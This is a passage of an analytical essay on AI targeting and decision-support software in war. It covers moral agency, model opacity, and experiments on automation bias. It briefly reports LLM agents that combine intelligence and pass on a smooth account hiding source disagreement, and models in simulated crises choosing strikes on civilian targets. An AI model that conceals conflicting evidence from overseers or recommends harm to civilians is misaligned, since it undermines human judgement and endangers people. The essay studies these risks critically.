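"Cannot be ensured" could mean that people who use these systems are unable to act as moral agents, or, more weakly, that the systems reduce people's agency and nobody can guarantee that enough of it remains. Most of Schwarz's wording in 2021 fits the weaker claim. She writes that the limits "hamper" moral agency "considerably", that control becomes "very difficult", and that she is "doubtful" that enough control remains for a morally meaningful decision. In her evidence to Parliament, she went further and wrote that the three limits "eradicate the human ability to make appropriate moral decisions".

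The premises support only the weaker claim. They describe tendencies, and Sharkey himself holds that people can override automatic reasoning when a situation is new or demands attention. Schwarz concedes that training, expertise and long experience with a particular system might overcome the cognitive limits. She doubts that this will happen often, because AI systems need frequent updates and operators may never reliably learn how the current version behaves. But if training could work in some cases, agency is not impossible.

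The stronger claim also fits badly with the theory of responsibility that Schwarz uses. Even the major with the unfamiliar building would probably pass Fischer and Ravizza's test for control. To show that the major has no moral agency at all, Schwarz would need a more demanding theory, or a reason to think that a targeting screen takes over a person's decisions as hypnosis does. Schwarz goes some way towards a more demanding theory by requiring "ethical awareness", the ability to assess the values and interests at stake in a situation.

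She also concedes that meaningful human control remains useful as a legal concept. It can secure a minimum of human involvement, and it gives campaigners an answer to the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. This concession is compatible with either claim, since a law can require a person to take part without guaranteeing that they judge well.

The weaker claim is still serious, because when a mistake kills a family, it may not be enough that the officer probably exercised judgement. But militaries have never been able to guarantee moral agency. An exhausted infantryman may fire without thinking, and an artillery officer may shell coordinates that he heard over the radio and can't check. The claim counts against AI in particular only if the software leaves less room for judgement than the methods it replaces. Schwarz makes that comparison for a commander's recommendation, but not for the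 long search through maps, reports and video that people did before targeting software, when they also got tired, missed things and trusted labels.

### Bode's distributed agency

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, also rejects the idea that a person directs the machine from outside it. She uses "distributed agency" to mean the capacity to decide and act that emerges when people and AI systems work together. She places ways of working on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for people to those that leave more for the machine. She can therefore treat the loss of human agency as a matter of degree that varies between tasks and over time.

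Bode criticises the habit in military planning of dividing work between humans and machines according to what each does better. Handing a task to a machine changes the tasks left to humans. If software searches for targets, the officer's job becomes checking a stream of mostly plausible results, and researchers have known for decades that people are poor at staying vigilant when they monitor automatic processes.

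Bode writes that if the balance tilts towards the machine, the moral agency of those who use force and of those subjected to it will be "reduced or perhaps even lost". This is weaker support for Schwarz than it may appear, because Bode bases this point on work that Schwarz wrote with Neil Renic. More usefully, she advises militaries to map where each of their practices lies on the spectrum and decide which positions they can accept. She suggests that machine-heavy practices may be less problematic for processing data than for nominating targets.

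Both suggestions are hard to apply. The spectrum has no units, and Bode doesn't explain how an army would tell whether one practice leaves more room for people than another. Processing is also hard to separate from nominating, since a program that only sorts drone video affects which garages anyone can nominate.

The term "distributed" could also mislead by suggesting that moral agency is spread across the network along with other forms of agency, and that the software carries part of the burden. Schwarz argues that the whole task of moral agency falls to humans, because only they can judge from a history of relations with other humans. Bode points out that much of what looks like machine agency comes from programmers' choices. An officer who follows a recommendation is then partly following strangers whose assumptions she cannot question. Hayles (2022) writes in *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*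 that there are "alarmingly few" ethical frameworks for such collectives, because most concentrate on individual humans.

### When the software only recommends

Schwarz's 2021 article is about lethal autonomous weapons, but she deliberately included systems that keep a person in the targeting process. Her main examples, Maven and ATLAS, only recommend targets. Her argument therefore already covers decision support, though some of its premises are weaker there and others are stronger.

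The temporal limit weakens because nothing happens until the officer approves. If she is slow, the army misses the chance to strike a target. Wiener's fear that a machine will act before its owner can intervene hardly applies.

The time pressure also has a different source. Phalanx has to work in seconds because a missile arrives in seconds, whereas a recommendation can wait on a screen. If the major has two minutes, that is because the enemy commanders are about to leave, or because her superiors expect quick answers, an expectation they can change. Especially with planned targets, much of the time pressure comes from the organisation, so it is misleading to blame it on the nature of AI.

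The cognitive and epistemic limits matter more, because the software may have influenced every earlier step, leaving the person's judgement as the only safeguard. Sharkey distinguishes five forms of control, from a human who deliberates before any attack to a weapon that selects and attacks targets alone. Decision-support systems that nominate targets fall under two of them. In one, a program offers a list from which a person chooses. Sharkey thinks this "could be acceptable" if the person has the time and quiet to deliberate, but he is wary of ranked lists, because people may simply take the target at the top. In the other, the program selects a single target that a person must approve, which he calls unacceptable.

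His objection to single nominations is striking, since approving them is what many militaries mean by keeping a human in the loop. His evidence is thin. It comes from one experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, who found that people supervising Tomahawk missiles with this kind of interface became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. An officer with a single nomination and two days to check it also seems better placed than one with ten minutes to choose from a list of forty. Time and independent information probably matter more than how many targets the program offers.

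Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt Sharkey's classification into "if-then" rules, in which the kind of shared control the law should require depends on the mission, the place and how the system performs its tasks. Among other conditions, the rules must preserve moral agency. The approach assumes that some combinations of person and machine leave enough room for it, which is consistent with the weaker version of Schwarz's conclusion but not the stronger one.

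Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, turns from the operator to the surrounding institutions and applies her worry explicitly to decision-support systems. One of her reasons is that AI systems keep changing. Drone systems reportedly need updates every six to twelve weeks to remain effective, and she expects AI systems to need them more often. Each substantial update may impair something that worked before, so the system needs testing again, and armies at war are reluctant to spend time on tests. Frequent updates also strengthen her reply about training. An officer who learnt that the software mistakes internet cafés for command posts may be watching for a fault that an update has removed, and miss one that it introduced.

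Her point about money gives the speed premise a commercial basis. By her account, venture capital investors have put some $130 billion into military technology start-ups since 2021 and expect high returns within a few years. That gives them an interest in quick contracts and wide use, regardless of what officers need to judge well. These start-ups still have a small share of the defence market, so for now this interest puts pressure on procurement but does not determine what armies buy.

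Schwarz also expects militaries to move from recognising targets to discovering them. When software recognises a target, an officer already has a reason to look for a particular rocket launcher and asks whether this vehicle is the one. When it discovers a target, the program marks somebody as suspicious and so also supplies the reason. Schwarz calls this shift "highly plausible" and compares it to the "disposition matrix" that the United States used to produce targets in the early 2010s. Officers would have much less to check a recommendation against, since they would have no suspicion of their own.

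In the same article, Schwarz asks governments to focus more on when and how not to use AI in military action, and to be willing to do without it where the risks exceed the benefits. This leaves the most important moral choice to the people who decide whether an officer should have such a program at all. Those people also depend on test results and sales claims they may not be able to check, but they normally have months to decide.

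## Can people judge whether a recommendation is sound?

The limit on knowledge that Schwarz describes could remain even if officers had plenty of time. Some of the opacity behind it comes from military and commercial secrecy, but much comes from how the programs work.

### From a picture to a percentage

A program that recognises vehicles receives a drone picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. It multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one score for each kind of object the program can recognise. Suppose the scores are 3 for "rocket launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". The program converts them to percentages with a standard formula, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives about 84%, 11%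 and 4%, and the screen shows "rocket launcher, 84%".

Engineers supplied thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing a rule for what a rocket launcher looks like. A training procedure then adjusted the model's weights, often millions of them, until the correct label tended to get the highest score. Training can use any feature that separates the labels in those pictures, so if the launchers usually stood beside trees, trees raise the score for "rocket launcher". Launch tubes and a row of trees can both lead to a score of 84%, so an officer can't tell from the score which features produced it. An engineer with access to every weight would also struggle, because no single weight stands for tubes or trees.

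The percentage is also easy to misread. The program divides 100% among the labels it can assign, here launchers, lorries and buses, even if the picture shows a crane. The percentage can be taken as the program's accuracy only if someone has checked that the two match. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, in which the two figures were far apart. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data it was right about 25% of the time, with a confidence of 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. The article gives no further results, so the test shows that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

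### The wolf and the tank

Besides the program that told wolves from dogs by the snow, Schwarz describes one that was meant to detect tanks but had learnt to recognise the weather. Researchers deliberately trained the wolf program to make its mistake, and the tank story may be apocryphal.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, to test whether people would notice the flaw. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment is not evidence that engineers make this mistake by accident.

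The evidence about what people noticed is more useful to Schwarz. In the study, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of the program's answers, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. Ten of the students trusted the program, and only 12 mentioned the snow. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had led to the answer, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, but more than a third of these trained students initially trusted a crude program despite seeing two of its mistakes, and an officer who approves strikes rarely gets to see the mistakes at all.

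The tank program probably never existed. Schwarz takes the story from a 2017 blog post, in which a network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the photographs with tanks were all taken under cloud. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of versions and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s, after which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that the speaker's program had only learnt to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and the project probably described in the talk processed its pictures in a way that removed differences in overall brightness.

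The same problem has been documented in radar image recognition. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition programs on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The best programs now identify about 99% correctly. But by 2004 researchers had noticed that the ground around each vehicle reveals its type. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to backgrounds that look alike in the training and test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicles and left only a narrow border of ground. The program still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

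Shaya then used a newer set of images, with 40 types of civilian vehicle. After training on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, the program was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes. In factories, towns and woodland it was right 22.8% of the time. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the background had misled the program, but most of the loss had other causes. Shaya's paper shows that a program can do very well in tests for reasons that don't hold in other terrain, which is the point Schwarz used the tank story to make. The paper is a single-author preprint about research datasets, though, and doesn't show that any system in military use has this fault.

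### What never reaches the screen

An officer can examine a picture put in front of her, but much of the software's influence comes earlier, when programs determine where a drone films, which detections count as the same lorry, which reports matter and where the list of targets ends. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their invented example, an analyst asks for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. This system is fairly good because it shows its sources, but if it has left out a report that a family moved in above a listed garage last week, the analyst has no reason to look for it.

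The software's definition of a threat can also limit what a commander is able to judge. Anna Rosalie Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) discusses software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave, and so needs some assumption about what a threat looks like. A civilian who moves unusually because of a disability may not resemble anyone in the training data, and the software may flag him. A commander who sees only the flag, and not the disability, can't correct the mistake. Greipl expects commanders to miss such errors most easily when the errors match what they already believe.

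Ordinary record-keeping failures can have the same effect. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on *Los Angeles Times* reporting, points to ageing target databases and a missed note that the building was a school. Whoever approved the strike may never have seen the note. Some targeting experts conclude that the military needs more automation, such as a program that compares each target with Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to check. They have a point, because software can also show officers information they would otherwise miss.

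Language models now make some of these upstream choices. With older software for combining intelligence, engineers had to decide in advance what would trigger an alert. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps, sends sensors to collect more data and decides when to ask a human. A commander could tell the agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and have it find out which one. In another case, a drone may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number. The agent interprets the disagreement and passes on a coherent account. An officer who reads only that account may not learn that the sources disagreed.

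Davidovic concludes that human judgement becomes "ineffectual" wherever such AI agents combine the data, even if a person approves the strike. She compares the person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. If the prosecutor then charges an innocent man, it is mainly because of what the officer chose to pass on, and her signature explains very little.

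The comparison is a good one, but police officers and intelligence analysts left things out of files long before language models existed. The law deals with this partly by giving the accused a lawyer who can produce the video, but people in a building on a target list have no lawyer, whether a person or a program compiled the list. An objection specific to language models must therefore be that their omissions are harder to discover. A commander can ask an analyst which reports he threw away and why. Davidovic thinks people couldn't follow an agent's many choices in real time without help from another program, which would have to do some interpreting itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require readable logs of a system's reasoning. Logs would help investigators afterwards more than they would help an officer on duty.

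Davidovic admits that it is unclear how far militaries have got with such agents. Her main example of a system for combining battlefield data is Lattice, made by the American company Anduril, and there is no public evidence that Lattice relies on a language model. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The choice of model may matter as well. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three commercial models act as nations in 90 simulated crises. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. These were general-purpose models in a game, and newer ones have since replaced them. An officer using one model would not normally see what another would have proposed.

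### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Engineers have tried to address opacity by making software explain its recommendations. A programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, promised machine-learning systems able to "explain their rationale". *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of software that helps people assess tutoring, describes earlier results on whether explanations help as mixed. Explanations of cause and effect have helped people notice unreliable advice, while overly complex ones have misled them. Wrong explanations in both words and pictures misled people doubly, but people grew more suspicious when the words and pictures conflicted.

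*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that measured separately how people responded to correct and incorrect AI advice. When the AI was right, written reasons raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it when shown no reasons and 37.7% did so when shown them, a difference small enough to be chance. The reasons therefore made people more likely to follow good advice but no better at catching bad advice. The second result matters most for civilians, who could be attacked by mistake.

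This seems to conflict with the wolf experiment, where explanations made nearly everyone see the problem, but the students there were judging a whole program with one crude fault. Ribeiro and colleagues got a similar result with two programs that classified texts as Christian or atheist. The worse program scored higher on its own test data, 94.0% against 88.6%, because it relied on things like authors' names. On new websites it scored 57.3%, against 69.0% for the other. People with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better program when they saw which words had influenced each one. Explanations may therefore help more when a ministry chooses software than when an officer has to judge a single recommendation.

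Snow and authors' names are also easy to recognise as irrelevant, but an officer looking at a radar image or a pattern of phone calls may not know which features should matter. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that people can check a program's work if its task is narrow enough that they can intuit what the results should look like. That is plausible for spotting tanks on a road, but much less so for ranking forty sites by military value.

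A different approach is to show people the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes methods that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves from methods that help them understand the system. For the garage, the system could explain that the night traffic resembles that of known depots, or it could show an officer the drone video, in which she might notice that the lorries are delivering bread. She needs time to watch the video, and it helps only with mistakes visible in it.

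### Sources that nobody can fully check

Commanders have long acted on information they couldn't check. A radar operator may not know how the set distinguishes an aircraft from a flock of birds, and an informant may have a private reason for naming his neighbour. Armies deal with this by learning how often a source is right and in what conditions. By this reasoning, officers don't need to know how a targeting program works, any more than how a radar set works, as long as they know its error rate.

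Schwarz would answer by contrasting a program with a commander whose prejudices the operator knows. The operator can't see how the commander thinks, but can use those prejudices to guess where he will go wrong.

Suppose a program nominated 1,000 buildings as weapons stores last year, and later checks confirmed 900 of them. The checks confirmed 855 of the 900 inland buildings (95%), but only 45 of the 100 in the port district, where fishermen stack long crates that look like rocket boxes. An officer who has heard only that the program is right 90% of the time will think that a building it nominates in the port is very probably a weapons store, when it more likely isn't.

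If the army counts mistakes by district, the officer can use the error rates to decide how much checking to require, even if she doesn't know about the crates. She can demand a drone flight or a report from the ground for every nomination in the port and ask for less inland. Even inland, one nomination in twenty is wrong, and she can't tell from the rate which ones. She might accept that risk for an isolated shed and refuse it for a block of flats.

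Finding the bad district would take few checks. If the program were right 90% of the time in the port too, ten nominations there would include five or more mistakes only about once in 600 tries. But checking is hard when the building is rubble in enemy territory, and someone has to think of sorting the results by district rather than by season or camera angle. In Shaya's tests, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's viewing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. The figure on the screen may give no warning, as the Air Force test showed.

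If the program were a colonel with the same record, an officer who knew that he had spent his whole career inland and despised the people of the port would distrust his nominations there on her first day, before anyone had counted his errors. Schwarz is right that being able to judge a person this way is an advantage, though a page on where the training pictures came from could provide some of it for software. Anyone who knew that Shaya's program had trained only on sandstone and bare soil would have been wary of using it in a town, though few would have guessed that its accuracy would fall from 97% to 23%.

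A known error rate helps least with the agents Davidovic describes, because error rates are useful for sources that behave much the same way each time. An agent with a memory may treat two similar buildings differently because of something it recorded last week, and Davidovic points out that an observer may not be able to tell whether the agent had more information than the observer or made a mistake. Unless an army can establish how often such an agent is wrong in a particular kind of case, an officer can test its recommendation only against evidence the agent did not select.

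## Do people defer to machine advice about killing?

An officer who can't check a recommendation against other evidence has to decide how far to trust the program. Schwarz expects officers to trust it too much, because people who work with computers tend to treat the machine as the expert. Several research groups have recently tested this in simulated attacks, some with officer cadets as participants, and their results conflict. In one pair of experiments, most people changed their minds when a robot's random advice contradicted them. In another experiment, the software's output had no detectable effect on cadets.

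### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook or not seek evidence against it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two resulting errors in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. An officer might approve a strike on the garage because the software recommends it, although the drone video shows men unloading bread. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. An officer might overlook an ambulance near a target because the software, which usually flags ambulances, missed it.

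People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. With the Patriot air-defence system, the problem was too much trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the system's automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

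Horowitz and Kahn call reliance on a machine a bias only when people rely on it more than its reliability warrants. Suppose an officer working alone would classify 70 out of 100 vehicles correctly, and a program would classify 90 correctly. She would make fewer mistakes by always following the program than by always trusting herself, and she could do better than the program only by spotting some of its ten errors. We therefore can't learn much from how often people change their answers unless we also know how good the advice was and what they could have known about it.

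### Random advice from a robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence of deference. The researchers ran the same simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried.

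After the participant answered, a robot gave its own opinion. The participant answered again and then chose to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that participants would not see never firing as the safe choice.

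When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they switched in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of their first answers were right, but only 53.8% were right after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a right one. Most first answers were right, so participants who switched usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

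The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants who dealt with an animated humanoid switched in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for those who dealt with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. The small difference makes the experiment more relevant to targeting software, which doesn't look human.

But the participants' behaviour was more reasonable than these figures suggest. Their self-rated initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100, and those who switched had been less sure than those who didn't. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they couldn't find out that it was guessing. A person with a hazy memory of a picture may sensibly accept a second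 opinion from someone who seems to have seen it more clearly.

A human adviser might have had the same effect. Holbrook and colleagues did not test one, but a dissertation by Wolff compared AI and human advice in nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others, and the two influenced people about equally. The drone experiments show that unsure people will follow an adviser whose record they don't know, even when lives are supposedly at stake. Schwarz's argument about computers and experts requires that a machine have more authority than a colleague would, which the experiments don't show.

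### Labels that cadets seemed to ignore

Dobos and colleagues found nothing like this among 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one setting, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin and approached a friendly soldier. In the other, someone carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The cadets could click the mouse to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

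Some clips carried boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. How often cadets made the right decision depended on what the stranger was holding and, in the second setting, also on the stranger's sex. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect in any of the four analyses.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw, and may have disregarded the labels because they were warned at the start that labels could be wrong. But the cadets often misjudged what they saw in the cabin clips. The article gives model coefficients instead of percentages. If the model is an ordinary logistic regression, the coefficients for the sharper footage imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle and about 29% of the time when he had a camera, so they apparently shot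 at most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, but the cadets seem to have made little use of them.

The finding of "no effect" is also less certain than it sounds. Eighty-one people made 12 decisions each, and the analysis divided these 972 decisions into four groups. For the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of a correct label is zero, but the margin of error includes effects large enough to turn an even chance of deciding correctly into 60% or 40%. An effect of that size would matter a great deal over hundreds of strikes. In the other setting, cadets were right about 95% of the time, so correct labels could hardly have improved their decisions. Wrong labels could still have misled them, but apparently seldom did.

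### What people know about AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

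People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Their measure of background combined knowledge of AI with experience of using it and familiarity from news or friends. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the upper end of the scale probably reflects exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

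Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the survey group in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. In rounds with wrong advice, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the survey group 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

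Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected about 45% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But it counts 516 such rounds for the cadets, nearly as many as the roughly 524 easy rounds in which they should have received any AI advice (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice).

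It isn't clear why the cadets were harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues point to military training and education about AI, since the cadets scored much higher on background in AI. In their statistical model, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, though a simple model could miss a curved relationship like the one in the larger survey. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, against 52% for the public, who were barely better than guessing. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and many more of them were men.

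Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thinks it shows that training could reduce automation bias.

The cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from advisers described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% from those described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the higher rate for extensively tested advisers as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in an army with accurate test reports. In the experiment, however, the descriptions were unrelated to the quality of the advice, because the researchers had made all of it right or wrong at random.

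### Feeling responsible for the choice

An officer who doesn't follow bad advice may still feel that the decision is less her own when a machine takes part in it. Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (*Fire! Do Not Fire!*, 2023) gave 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy a simplified radar display on which they could attack an enemy position. The enemy would kill five allies if they held back, but attacking risked killing any allies close to the target. With ten allies at a 30% risk, for example, attacking would kill three on average, so it was the better choice. With 30 allies at a 20% risk, attacking would kill six on average, so holding back was better.

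The cadets first did the task with basic help in seeing distances, then with either a scale showing the risk to allies or a yes-or-no recommendation added. Afterwards they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from –100 to 100. The average was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. How often they attacked did not change significantly.

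Participants chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with the recommendation (95.8%) than with the risk scale (92.6%). This isn't much evidence about moral judgement, since the program had done the arithmetic for them.

In the group's later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators with an "aggressive" AI, a "conservative" AI or none. Their decisions in the morally difficult cases shifted with the AI's advice, and they felt less responsible when working with either AI. This comes closer to Schwarz's worry than the earlier experiment. If a program's advice can affect how readily officers attack, whoever sets its threshold for recommending an attack influences every officer who uses it.

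Both experiments also measured the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to judge the time between their own deliberate act and its effect as shorter than it is, so researchers ask them to estimate the interval and treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In the 2023 experiment, assistance made no significant difference to the estimates. The cadets' estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency in the dilemmas than in the easy cases, whereas those in the 2025 experiment suggested a stronger one. Until someone explains the contradiction, researchers can't use this measure to settle how officers experience such decisions.

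Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when software limits a person's choices. They had 274 people oversee a self-flying delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, for instance in bad weather, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to choose a rescue action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but the software made six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. The right action was available in every round except the last, when every action led to a crash. The participants then answered questions about responsibility.

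People with one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Those with one action also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. They decided faster and more accurately, because the software had already picked the right answer. It is unclear whether they shifted responsibility to the AI, because the abstract reports no change and the results section reports a significant one.

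The experiment has some bearing on Sharkey's objection to software that puts a single target to an officer for approval, and it suggests that a second real option may be enough to preserve a feeling of responsibility. But choosing how to rescue a drone differs from choosing whether to strike, because a participant who rejected every action failed to save the drone, while an officer who rejects a strike leaves the building standing. This probably explains why participants rejected all the actions in under 2% of about 2,800 decisions (the paper's figures add up to 50 rejections in the results and 44 in the discussion). This low rate is not evidence that people approve strikes automatically.

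Feeling less responsible can also be accurate. The people who could select only one action had less control, and their answers reflected it. The people with several options felt more responsible, even though none of their choices could have prevented the crash they had just seen.

Soldiers following orders may feel less responsible even when no AI is involved. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes a brain-imaging study in which 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians made moral decisions either freely or under orders, and reports that they felt less responsible when obeying. If software recommendations have a similar effect, an officer using targeting software should be compared with one under a colonel's orders, who may not have felt wholly responsible either.

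### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how much evidence people could check when the advice arrived. In the robot experiments, the marked picture was gone and participants had only their memory of it. The Australian cadets could keep watching the stranger, and in the easy aircraft rounds participants could check the features against a guide. One would expect people to rely more on advice when they have less to check it against, and the least confident participants in the robot experiments did switch most. But the Australian cadets apparently misjudged many of the people with cameras and still didn't use the labels. They may have been wrong without feeling unsure. If so, deference depends on how unsure people feel, which can differ a good deal from how likely they are to be wrong.

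The form of the advice also differed. The robot told participants whether they were looking at enemies or allies, and if they kept their first answer, it objected again before they decided whether to fire. The Australian clips only labelled objects, and the cadet still had to work out whether the stranger meant harm. Salatino and colleagues conclude from earlier research that software recommending a decision helps people more when it is right, and harms them more when it is wrong, than software that only supplies information. If so, a list of possible targets with sources would be less risky than a single recommendation to strike.

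Warnings can't fully explain the difference. The Australian researchers warned cadets that labels might be wrong, but the robot also told people it could make mistakes, and most followed its advice anyway. But the warnings were not equally strong. The cadets were told that labels "can be correct or incorrect", while the robot presented itself as a capable partner with some flaws.

Experience probably also matters. The Australian cadets were familiar with shooting scenarios from their training, and almost half had taken a university course in military ethics. The students and online participants had probably never done anything like the robot task. But the 2025 experiment also used cadets, and advice did influence them, so being a soldier is not enough to prevent this. Chance may also explain part of the gap between the results, because the Australian study was too small to rule out a moderate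 effect. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would have to vary them within one experiment, for example by giving the same cadets clear and blurred footage with both labels and verdicts.

### What simulations can't show

Participants in these experiments know that nobody will die. Real stakes might make an officer examine the evidence more carefully, or stress might make her rely more on the software. Holbrook and colleagues expect demanding and frightening situations to increase trust in machines, but they acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedure. Accounts from soldiers who have used such systems in war can help, but they lack controlled comparisons.

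The advice was also unrealistic because it was wrong half the time, which is worse than an army would knowingly accept. The experiments may understate the danger as a result. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has more reason to trust the next one, and less practice in finding a bad one, than someone who started the task ten minutes ago.

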